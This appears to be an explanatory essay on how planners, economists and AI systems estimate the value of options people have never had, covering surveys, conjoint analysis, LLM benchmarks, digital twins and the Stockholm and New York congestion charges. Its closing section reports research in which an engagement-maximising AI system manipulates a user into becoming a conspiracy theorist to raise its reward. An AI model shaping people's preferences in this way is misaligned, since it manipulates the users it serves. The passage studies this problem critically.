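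The benchmark reproduces this situation with choices between AI tools. In every example a model sees, the option the user picks combines a deep value with a surface feature. For instance, the user might always pick an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. After 5, 20 or 40 such examples, the model has to predict whether the user will pick an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The benchmark covers eleven values and twenty pairs of surface features, in settings such as healthcare and finance. When people were tested on the material, they matched the options to the right values and features 98% of the time.

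Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta chose the option that matched the user's value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Tradition was the only value that the models followed about half the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

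Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. We should expect this, because the value and the surface feature went together in every example, so more examples couldn't separate them. The examples are no better evidence that the user cares about avoiding harm than that the user likes formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to predict the option with the value. The 30% is best read as measuring the models' default, which leans towards surface features when the evidence fits both.

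A model that defaults to surface features is at a disadvantage with new options, because they often serve an old value in an unfamiliar form. Someone who has always voted to keep village post offices open may want old people to have services nearby, or may just like post offices. A van that brings the same services to each village would appeal to this voter only if they care about the services. Such a model would predict a vote against the van.

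### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, and some of these values can't be traded against one another on a single scale. A reward function leaves out the reasons. The researchers would rather have AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

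If they are right, it may be a mistake to search for the hidden weight Nadia gives a ferry, because she might have no settled preference about one until she has to think about it. She does already have reasons that bear on it, such as wanting to visit her mother on the other shore or disliking exhaust fumes. A system that understood those reasons could infer useful things about her interest in a ferry that her journeys to work could not reveal.

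Several papers from 2026 also criticise relying on preferences to align AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% never explained what they meant by values, and 87% relied on maximising utility. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so a high share using preferences was likely from the start. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that training on human feedback treats a moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if we judge systems only by whether they satisfy people's expressed preferences, we can't distinguish one that respects people from one that shapes what they want. *Position* (2026) argues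 that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI should not follow the sum of people's preferences.

Defenders of preferences can reasonably reply that even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise their preferences "wildly successful" in economics and other fields, and accept that reward learning can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. McFadden's BART forecast was such a task. Agreed standards also have gaps when options are new, because people negotiated them with familiar cases in mind. And a council with excellent reasons to build a tram still needs to know how many people will ride it, which depends on their preferences.

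The criticism is stronger when applied to how a system should use its estimates. A good adviser would not present an assumption as a finding, whether or not values reduce to preferences.

### Advising on a policy that nobody has tried

Suppose a council asks an AI system whether to close the main street to cars on Sundays, which the town has never done. The system uses years of traffic counts and shop sales to estimate that detours would cost the average household €2 per Sunday. The street has never been quiet during the day, so the records don't show how much anyone would value quiet. If the system fits a reward function to the traffic data and leaves quiet out, it will recommend against the closure, and the recommendation will seem to reflect what residents want.

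A better system would check whether its advice is the same under every reward function that fits the data. If closing the street also saved €3 per household in repairs, the closure would be worthwhile even if quiet were worth nothing, provided nobody dislikes it. Without that saving, the advice depends on which reward function is used. The system can tell the council that the closure is worthwhile if the average household values a quiet Sunday at more than €2, and that past behaviour does not show whether it does.

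The system should also report how bad a mistake would be. A trial closure needs little caution because the council can reopen the street the following week, but a road tunnel that would take ten years to pay for needs more. If the system is a language model, the council should ask it for several proposals and the reasons for each, since the first may be the most familiar rather than the best.

To learn what quiet is worth to residents, the council would have to ask them or close the street for a few Sundays.

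## Asking people about options they have never had

The council can ask residents about a quiet Sunday before it closes the street, because a question can describe something that has never happened. Ben's and Carla's receipts were consistent with almost any value for a boat trip, because no menu had ever included one. A survey can ask whether they would buy a ticket this month if a boat ran at €30. If they answer as they would act, Carla says yes and Ben says no, which shows that a trip is worth at least €30 to her and less than that to him. Economists call answers like these stated preferences.

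Surveys can cover most kinds of missing option. A researcher can ask about a week in orbit or a bridge that no villager could build alone, and the TikTok researchers used a survey to offer students a campus without the app. But nobody could have asked about basketball before it was invented. For a survey to work, people also have to understand the description and answer as they would if real money were at stake.

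### Contingent valuation

Contingent valuation asks people what they would pay for something, usually a public good such as a clean river. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) traces the idea to economists in the 1940s who suggested that a survey could stand in for a referendum. A good survey describes a problem, a plan for solving it, and a tax or utility bill that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead. Researchers then give each person one randomly chosen cost and ask whether they would support the plan at that cost.

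Suppose the council asks four random groups of households whether they would pay for each quiet Sunday, at a price of €1 for the first group, €2 for the second, €4 for the third and €8 for the fourth. The question leaves aside the detours, which the council has already counted. The shares saying yes are 80%, 60%, 35% and 10%. About 10% of households therefore value a quiet Sunday at €8 or more, another 25% at €4 to €8, another 25% at €2 to €4, and another 20% at €1 to €2. Counting every household at the bottom of its range gives an average of €2.50, which is more than the €2 that detours would cost.

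Surveys can also estimate the value people place on things they never use. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Carson and other researchers asked Americans what they would pay to prevent a similar spill, and estimated a total of about $3 billion. Another team, which included Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, put the loss from cancelled recreation trips at $4 million. Most of the $3 billion came from people who cared about a coast they would never visit, and travel records don't capture that concern. The questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards, because the researchers had to explain the prevention plan to people who knew little about oil shipping.

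### Conjoint analysis

In conjoint analysis, people choose between described options, and researchers work out the value of each feature from those choices. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the most common version, in which each person chooses several times from a few products that differ in features and price, with the option to choose none.

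The quiet tram example shows how this can recover the value of a feature that no product yet has. Bus fares showed that commuters would pay €2 extra for the fast bus, but both buses were equally noisy, so the fares were consistent with any value commuters might place on quiet. Suppose a researcher now asks a large group of commuters three questions.

| Cheaper ride | More expensive ride | Share choosing the more expensive ride |
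|---|---|---|
| Slow bus, €2 | Fast bus, €3 | 73% |
| Slow bus, €2 | Fast bus, €5 | 27% |
| Fast bus, €3 | Tram, equally fast but 5 points quieter, €5 | 62% |

In a logit model, the log-odds of choosing the fast bus equal its utility minus that of the slow bus. Raising the fast bus's fare by €2 cut its share from 73% to 27%, which lowered the log-odds from about 1 to about −1, so each euro is worth about one unit of utility. The log-odds would be 0 if the fast bus cost €2 more than the slow one, so its extra speed is worth €2, which agrees with the real fares.

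In the third question, the log-odds are about 0.5 even though the tram costs €2 more and is no faster, so the quiet must be worth about €2.50, or 50 cents a point. The researcher can predict that about 18% of commuters would choose the tram if it cost €4 more than the fast bus.

The method works because the researcher decides which features go together. Every real vehicle may be either slow and noisy or fast and quiet, but a survey can describe a slow, quiet one. Banzhaf's range of values for the Appalachian clean-up came from answers of this kind. However, the accuracy of the 50 cents a point depends on how accurately the commuters imagine the sound of a tram with a quiet score of 8.

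### How far answers exceed payments

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually do, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias. To measure it, researchers ask some people what they would pay and have others spend real money. In one common method for using real money, a person names the most they would pay for a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount they named, they have to buy the mug at that price. Someone who values the mug at €5 has no reason to name any other amount. If they said €8, they might have to buy it for €7, and if they said €3, they might miss the chance to buy it for €4.

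*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, reviewed 28 studies and found that people typically overstated values by much less than the widely believed factor of two or three. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, though a few extreme results pulled the average up. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 115 comparisons for ordinary consumer goods and services and found an average overstatement of 21%. In 16 of the comparisons, people understated what they would pay.

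The size of the error depends on the product and the question. The table shows what Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts for groups that do not consist only of students.

| Predicted overstatement | Asking directly for a price | Conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 9% | 19% |
| Specialty goods, which buyers search hard for | 28% | 40% |

Marketing textbooks often recommend conjoint analysis because it resembles shopping, so its larger error is surprising. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people who make many choices in a row may compare the prices with one another and pay less attention to the overall price level.

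The average overstatement was about 26% for innovations, which people know less about, and 19% for established products. But the difference disappeared once Schmidt and Bijmolt accounted for the type of product and the design of each study. This is good evidence that novelty alone doesn't make survey answers much worse, at least for products that companies have already made. The comparison can't include options that don't exist yet, because researchers can't observe a real payment without a finished product to sell. A company can use only hypothetical questions at that stage, as Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues note in *Hitting the bullseye*.

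An error of this size can change a decision. If residents overstated the value of a quiet Sunday by 21%, the council's estimate of €2.50 should be about €2.07, which is still more than the cost of detours. If they overstated it by 35%, it should be about €1.85, and the survey no longer shows that the closure is worthwhile.

Researchers can sometimes correct the answers. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) reviews ways to design better questions and to adjust answers based on how certain people say they are. Researchers can also compare the survey with real choices about a familiar feature. If commuters had said that the fast bus was worth €2.40 extra, when their choices at real fares showed €2, the researcher could have reduced the value of quiet by the same proportion, from €2.50 to about €2.08. This assumes that people exaggerate equally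 about speed and quiet, which the researcher can't check from the fares.

### Purchase intentions for new products

Companies often ask people how likely they are to buy a product instead of what they would pay. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, describes the usual question, which asks about a particular period and offers five answers, from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Companies use the answers to decide whether a new product is worth launching. People who plan to buy a car may not do so, for instance because they lose their job or the launch is late. Less often, people buy one after saying they wouldn't, for instance because their old car breaks down.

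In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz (2000) found that forecasts based on people's stated intentions to buy were more accurate than forecasts that simply extended past sales. A company with a new product has no past sales to extend, so it depends more on intentions, although they are a poorer guide for new products. In the 2007 published version of *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (1997), Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta reported that intentions correlated more closely with purchases for existing products than for new ones.

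A weaker correlation makes a forecast less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the forecast will be too high or too low. According to Carson, surveys tend to predict too many sales of new products and too few of existing ones. He and Theodore Groves attribute this to respondents' incentives. Someone who might want a new product has reason to say yes, because this makes a launch more likely and they can decide later whether to buy. Someone who already buys a product has reason to sound reluctant, because this might keep the price down.

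People may also sincerely intend to buy something very new and then not buy it. In field studies, Alexander (2008) compared really new products with improved versions of familiar ones. People formed fewer long-term intentions to buy the really new products. They also acted on those intentions less often, and the difference grew over time.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 plan to buy an improved phone and 12 do, while 10 plan to buy an entirely new device and 3 do. A company that applied the phone's follow-through rate to the new device would expect 6 buyers, twice as many as it gets. The forecast already accounts for people's lower interest in the new device, because it starts from the 10 who planned to buy it, so the error comes from the follow-through rate.

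Survey answers often overstate the value of new options, so a planner who uses them uncorrected to replace a learner's default of zero could go from undervaluing an option to overvaluing it. But weak first sales don't prove that the answers were wrong about a product's eventual value, because people's views can change once they have tried it.

### Hausman's critique and Carson's defence

Hausman, who had valued Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios from sales data, thinks contingent valuation cannot be fixed. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he lists three problems that he believes years of research have failed to solve. People overstate what they would pay, and they ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Their answers also depend too little on how much of the good the survey offers, which suggests to him that respondents are "essentially inventing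 their answers on the fly".

To detect the last problem, Hausman proposes testing whether answers add up. Suppose one group would pay €20 per person to clean a lake. A second group, told that this lake is already clean, would pay €20 to clean another. A third group should then offer about €40 for both. If it offers only €22, people may be expressing general support for clean lakes, and neither €20 can be the value of a particular lake. Hausman predicts, but does not show by experiment, that surveys would fail this test if they asked about Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and a fictitious "Prince Andrew Sound".

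Critics often cite a shopping-mall survey in which researchers asked about protecting 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil, and people offered about the same sum whatever the number. Carson, whose article appeared in the same journal issue as Hausman's, replies that the survey also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. People who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to give different answers. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to save the larger share. Carson had also found 30 earlier tests in which people would pay more for a larger amount of a good. In two of the most careful surveys, they offered almost twice as much for the larger programme.

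These results show that people take quantity into account, but not that they do so enough. Hausman's test is stricter. Carson points out that students failed a similar test even with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. Failing it therefore doesn't show that survey answers are worse than real choices. But this defence is awkward because it also suggests that some real choices are a poor guide to what things are worth to people.

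Carson argues that the laboratory studies exaggerate the problem of overstatement, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that their answers will have no effect. In a good survey, people believe that the government may act on the results and make them pay. He and his colleagues compared survey values with values from real behaviour, such as the distance people travel to a fishing site or the extra they pay for a house in a pleasant area. Across 616 comparisons, the survey values were 11% lower on average.

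This is good evidence against a general tendency to overstate, but weaker evidence about unprecedented options, because researchers could make the comparison only where people had already been choosing. Ballot measures are closer to a new policy. In a few US studies, survey questions used nearly the same wording as a measure that people then voted on, and Carson reports that the survey results closely matched the votes.

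Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Exxon paid for much of the early research against contingent valuation, which appeared in a book Hausman edited. Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment. The US Department of Commerce then set up a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which concluded that well-conducted surveys were reliable enough to be a starting point for assessing damages in court. The argument has continued. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but did not claim to have settled it.

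Hausman would rather have no number than one from these surveys, and would leave the decision to politicians or to experts who estimate the cost of restoring the damage. Carson replies that leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit analysis gives it a value of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. His point is strong when officials only add up the numbers they have, but weaker if they know that something is missing. The council could reject the survey and still remember that quiet has some value, but it would have to decide about the closure without knowing whether that value is above €2.

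### Written instructions for AI systems

People also state their preferences when they write instructions for an AI system. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether a system can predict people's choices better from such instructions or from their earlier choices. They asked 267 US adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and made 13 further choices. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully.

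Ellis and Huang then asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to predict each person's later choices from different information.

| What the model had about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The model predicted 65% of the choices without knowing anything about the person, so seeing the person's past choices added 9 percentage points and seeing their instructions added 6. Two past choices from the more difficult questions were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by Claude worked almost as well as the past choices, so words could convey nearly as much, but people found it hard to write them. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. The results were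 similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, except that it was worse than Claude at writing instructions.

The choices gave more accurate predictions for 46% of people and the written instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Among people for whom one method was more accurate, 56% correctly judged which would work better for them, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. Two repeated earlier questions with prizes ten times as large, and most of the others changed the amounts or probabilities slightly. Every lottery consisted of sums of money and chances of winning them, so the first 13 choices contained information about every feature that mattered. The experiment therefore doesn't show that choices work better than instructions when an option is unprecedented. A fairer test would add something new in the second round, such as a prize paid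 after a year's delay.

The result would probably be reversed for Nadia's ferry. Neither her bus and train journeys nor a summary of them would help the system predict whether she would take a ferry, but she could tell it in one sentence that she would take one to visit her mother.

But the system also has to give that sentence enough weight. When a person's instructions and past choices led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. So someone whose new wish conflicts with their old habits could get different results from the two models.

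### Simulated consumers

Surveys take time and money, so some researchers ask language models to answer in place of customers. A simulated consumer is a model playing the part of a certain kind of customer, and a digital twin is a model that imitates a particular person, using information such as their past answers. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) proposes digital twins of customers for conjoint analysis, and *Large Behavior Model* (2026) proposes one for retail customers in general. (Google's recommender system used language models for a simpler task, proposing interests that it could then test on real viewers.)

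In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) built a simulated population for products with plenty of description but few past sales. Their model treats customers as a mix of types and uses sales data to adjust the share of each type. Suppose a language model reads the description of a coat and estimates that 10% of fashion lovers and 2% of bargain hunters would buy it. If 30% of customers are fashion lovers and the rest are bargain hunters, the model forecasts that 4.4% of customers will buy the coat. In a test on clothes from the retailer H&M, the method gave the best overall predictions among the models they compared.

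A new coat is mostly a new mix of familiar features, which favours the method. But the method could fail for a coat with a built-in heater if no earlier coat had one. Suppose two types of customer buy ordinary coats at the same rate, but none of the first type and 20% of the second would buy the heated coat. Sales of ordinary coats can't show how many customers belong to each type, so the forecast could be anything from 0 to 20%. Digital twins have the same problem if they rely on purchases, since twins of Ben and Carla would be identical.

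Twins built from much richer data have also been inaccurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2026), by Vicki Morwitz, Olivier Toubia and others, compared people with their twins in 19 studies. Each twin had the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. They were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information. Their answers also reflected stereotypes and were more rational than those of the people they imitated. Twins can get a high percentage of answers right without capturing how people differ, just as Claude could predict 65% of lottery choices without knowing who was choosing.

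A company may only need to know how many people will buy a product, and a simulated population could get that total right while being wrong about individuals. James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe tested this use in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, a working paper first circulated in 2023. They found that language models gave realistic estimates of what people would pay for familiar products and features. Further training on people's answers to earlier surveys made the estimates more accurate, even for new features of those products, but did not bring a similar improvement for new product categories. Newer models may do better, but the pattern is what we should expect if answers about one product help only with products that resemble it.

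## Preferences that form only after people try an option

A survey can measure someone's opinion of a new option only if they already have one. Suppose a resident tells the council in March that she opposes closing the main street to cars on Sundays. The council closes it for the summer anyway, and by September she wants the closure to be permanent. She may have had no settled view in March and answered from a general dislike of bans. Because she could do nothing about traffic noise, she may have told herself for years that it didn't bother her. Or she may have been unable to judge a quiet street until she had lived on one. Each explanation corresponds to a theory of preference and has different consequences for learning from past choices.

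### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Around 1970 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's ranking of two bets could depend on how researchers asked about them. Suppose one ticket gives a 90% chance of €10 and another a 10% chance of €90, so each is worth €9 on average. Many people would choose the first ticket, yet ask a higher price for the second when selling them. No single ranking can produce both answers. Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when they need one, using whatever the question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* gives a medical example from later research, in which people liked a treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the odds were the same.

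On this view, a past choice reflects both the person and how the choice was presented. Ana may not rank dumplings against soup until the lunch counter offers dumplings, and her ranking may then depend on whether the menu lists them as a snack or a main course. Latent demand would still exist in the economists' sense, but its size would depend on how the option is offered. The theory does not imply that this demand is higher than a learner's estimate.

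People can also lack a preference even after careful thought. Wang (2025) describes a test for this in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Suppose someone prefers neither of two jobs, and still prefers neither when one offers slightly more pay. The jobs can't have been equally good, because then the extra pay would have decided the choice. Revealed preference theory rules out such cases by assuming that people can rank every pair of options. Wang points out that people often resolve these cases by deliberating, and an analyst who saw only the final choice would conclude that they had preferred that option all along.

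The main objection is that people construct their preferences from things that are fairly stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked more than 400 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer only 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every consideration favoured one patient and most often when the considerations conflicted. So the theory gives limited reason to doubt forecasts about easy choices between familiar things, such as McFadden's forecast for BART. It matters more when an option is new and the trade-offs are hard.

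### Preferences that shrink to fit the menu

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable as a model and argues that people often stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village with no reliable clean water, who seemed to feel no anger about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water and electricity.

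If preferences adapt in this way, both purchases and surveys will understate demand for things people have never been able to get. People in a village that has never had a clinic may sincerely say they don't need one. This is a reason to expect underestimates even if the analyst chooses a sensible default value.

But an outsider can't easily distinguish resignation from good judgement. Someone who is content without a car may have given up on owning one, or may have noticed that cars are expensive and the bus is fine. A planner who treats every modest answer as resignation can justify any project. Elster also recognised that some people want things more because they can't have them, which would push estimates the other way. He suggested a partial test, which is to see whether the preference lasts when the old restrictions return. It should last if it comes from learning, and change back if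 it merely follows the available options.

### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul considers a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never tasted a durian can't know what it tastes like from reading about it. Having a first child is even harder to judge in advance, because it also changes what a person cares about. Paul compares it to an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they now have the preferences of vampires.

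If preferences form only after people try an option, past choices and even the most carefully designed surveys would be useless for some options. For example, a childless person's purchases and stated plans reflect priorities formed without the experience of raising a child, and those priorities may soon change.

Paul's critics can reply that people can make a sensible decision about an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose 70% of people like you are glad they had a child and 30% regret it, and you count the first outcome as a gain of 10 and the second as a loss of 15. The average is a gain of 2.5, which favours having a child. This reply works well for parenthood because millions of people can report on it, though it assumes that people should judge the choice by the preferences they will have afterwards. It doesn't work for an option that nobody has ever had, because there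 are no reports to count.

### Stockholm's trial

Road pricing is a useful test of these theories because pollsters have asked people about it before and after they experienced it. Stockholm's mayor had promised no tolls, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. According to Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, drivers paid €1–2 each time they entered or left the inner city on weekdays from January to July 2006, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. The city then stopped the charge and held a referendum in September.

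*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked how people would vote. The table leaves out undecided people and adds the referendum.

| Date | State of the charge | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | Switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | Back for about four months | 65% |
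| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Support reached 72% in late 2013. The 2007 survey covered only the city, where support was usually about three points higher than in the whole county, so the change of sample may explain a small part of that year's jump.

Past choices predicted drivers' behaviour quite well. A standard transport model, based on how people had responded to differences in travel times and costs, forecast a 16% fall in traffic during charging hours, and the actual fall was 20%. Drivers' own reports were much less accurate. Even during the trial, their accounts of how they had changed their habits implied a 5–10% fall in private car trips, when the actual fall was about 30%. An analyst in 2005 could therefore have forecast the traffic from past journeys, but could not have predicted from either those journeys or a survey that two thirds of residents would come to approve of the charge.

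### New York's toll

New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter lower and midtown Manhattan on 5 January 2025. The polls moved less than Stockholm's and are harder to compare with one another because the questions changed. NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls* (2025) reports that in December 2024 Siena College asked voters whether they supported Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to bring in the toll. From March, Siena summarised Hochul's argument for the toll and President Trump's argument against it, then asked whether the toll should remain. Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) gives the later results.

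| New York State voters | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (introduce it?) | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 (keep it?) | 33% | 40% |
| May 2025 (keep it?) | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 (keep it?) | 37% | 44% |

The change was larger among voters in the city itself. WJCW's *Poll* (2025) found 32% of them for and 56% against in December, and 42% for and 35% against in March.

Much of this could come from the wording of the question. In a Morning Consult poll taken four weeks after the launch, 27% of state voters supported the toll and 47% opposed it, but 59% said that Trump should let it continue. So at least 32% wanted to keep a policy they did not say they supported. The figures come from *Poll* (2025) by the Partnership for New York City, a business group that favours the toll. A pollster who switched from "do you support it?" to "should it stay?" could find a big rise in approval without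 anyone changing their mind.

Quinnipiac asked the plainer question in both 2018 and 2025. In 2018, 42% favoured congestion pricing and 52% opposed it, according to Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018). Two months after the launch, 41% favoured it and 54% opposed it, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025). Support may have dipped before the launch and then recovered, as it did in Stockholm, but in these polls it was no higher after the launch than in 2018.

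People who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the toll by 66% to 32% in the Morning Consult poll. But drivers who hated the toll had the most reason to stop coming, and those who stopped no longer counted as frequent drivers, so the poll isn't good evidence that experience won people over.

### Why support rose

Support for the Stockholm charge rose, but Eliasson found that people's beliefs about its effects hardly improved. This counts against the usual explanation, that people came to like the charge when they saw that it worked. Slightly more people thought the charge reduced congestion once it began, but by 2010 and 2011 those beliefs had fallen back to about their 2004 level while support stayed high. Support also rose among people who held the same beliefs. It went from 35% at its lowest to 77% among those who expected or saw "some benefits", and more than tripled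 even among those who said the charge had no effect.

Each survey sampled different people, so supporters who forgot how bad the traffic used to be could have moved into the "no effect" group and raised its average support. Some people may have learned that the charge worked, become supporters, and later forgotten the reason. But support rose by another 12 points between 2006 and 2007 with no change in beliefs about the effects, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

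Learning about one's own life is a better candidate. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2009) concludes that attitudes changed because people found out how the charge affected their own well-being, which is close to Paul's account. Drivers had feared crowded trains and awkward changes to their routines, but most hardly noticed how they had adapted. Support rose from 15% to 53% among those who paid the charge often. But it rose by a similar amount among people without a car, who never had to adapt their driving.

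Researchers surveyed Gothenburg residents before and after the city introduced a congestion charge in January 2013, so that they could measure several explanations for the change in attitudes separately. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) found that status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever is already in place, explained most of the change. None of it came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

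This bias arises partly because losses feel larger than equal gains. Suppose a charge costs a driver €2 and saves her time worth €1.50 to her, and that losses weigh twice as much as gains. Before the charge starts, the €2 feels like a loss of €4 against a gain of €1.50, so she opposes it. A year later, abolishing it would give her back €2 but take away the saved time, which now feels like a loss of €3, so she opposes abolishing it, although she has learned nothing and cares about the same things as before.

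People might also stop opposing a policy once it seems settled. The timing in Stockholm helps to distinguish this from getting used to the charge. Support rose by 19 points between 2005 and April 2006, when the charge was still a trial awaiting a referendum, so few people can have thought it was settled. Support rose another 12 points after the referendum, when all the parties had accepted the charge and the new government had promised the revenue to a bypass. People may have stopped opposing the charge because it seemed settled, but the bypass could also explain this second rise. The smaller change in New York is consistent with the first explanation, since the president was still trying to end the toll, but the two cities differ in many other ways.

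Events in Stockholm also came close to Elster's test. Support for the charge was about as high in September as in April, even though the city had switched it off at the end of July. If people had simply favoured whatever rule was in force, support should have fallen. This counts against the simplest form of status quo bias, but the charge had been off for only a few weeks, and many voters may still have seen it as the existing policy and the vote as a decision on whether to keep it.

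Eliasson's interpretation is closer to Slovic's. Few people have a ready opinion about the efficient use of road space, so they base one on their views about something familiar, such as taxes, the environment or the freedom to drive. During the angry debate before the trial, support fell most among people who did not expect to pay, which self-interest can't explain. After the referendum, people came to see the charge more as a practical measure than as an attack on motorists. This would explain why opinion moved in the same direction in every group, but Eliasson calls the account partly speculative, and it is much easier to fit to past events than to use for a forecast.

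Asking people why they changed their minds would not resolve the matter. In 2006, 29% of people said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In the 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points.

The toll's effects in New York were hard to judge, even for specialists. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, compared the city with other large US cities and estimated that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. A presentation published by the Transportation Research Board (TRB) compared 2025 with 2024 and found that speeds rose 1% for trips within the zone. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and a driver who remembers last year's traffic can make only the second, simpler comparison.

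### Whose verdict counts

When people refuse an option before trying it and endorse it afterwards, their later verdict is more trustworthy to the extent that they changed their minds by learning about the option. If they merely got used to it, they might have come to approve of a worse scheme too, so their approval is weak evidence that this one was good. The earlier refusal has the same weakness, since people in 2005 were used to free roads.

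Adaptation can also make a bad change look acceptable. A driver who can no longer afford to enter the city may decide that there was never much to do there. In a later survey, this driver would look like someone who had come to approve of the charge.

The best judges are probably people who have recently lived with both arrangements and can still choose either. Stockholm's voters were in roughly that position when they voted on the congestion charge in September 2006, which is a good argument for holding a trial, switching the policy off and only then taking a vote. But somebody had to impose the trial on a public that mostly opposed it. Imposing something first and voting later is easier to defend for seven months of small payments than for a tunnel or anything else people can't undo.

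How people voted also depended on where they lived. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and all the votes combined showed a majority against the charge. Those municipalities were not a representative sample, since only places where polls already showed a majority against the charge held votes. But their residents also drove into Stockholm and had no say in the official result.

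### AI systems that change the tastes they measure

An AI system can change people's preferences by trying out new options on them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual single reward function with several, one for each state of mind a person could be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

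In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. The total after three is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions, each scored as it occurs, will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have much the same objective.

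They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count, and find a serious flaw in each. The table applies five of these rules to the Stockholm charge, treating the public as one person who dislikes the charge at first and likes it after a year.

| Whose judgement counts | Introduce the charge? | Main flaw of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | No | Locks in early opinions |
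| The person at each moment | Yes, if it lasts long enough | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Yes | Permits any influence that people end up endorsing |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Probably no | Rules out helpful changes of mind |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must prefer acting to doing nothing | No | May permit nothing at all |

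Trying the congestion charge probably changed views in Stockholm. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) found that people in cities without a charge still held views much like those of Stockholm residents before the city's trial.

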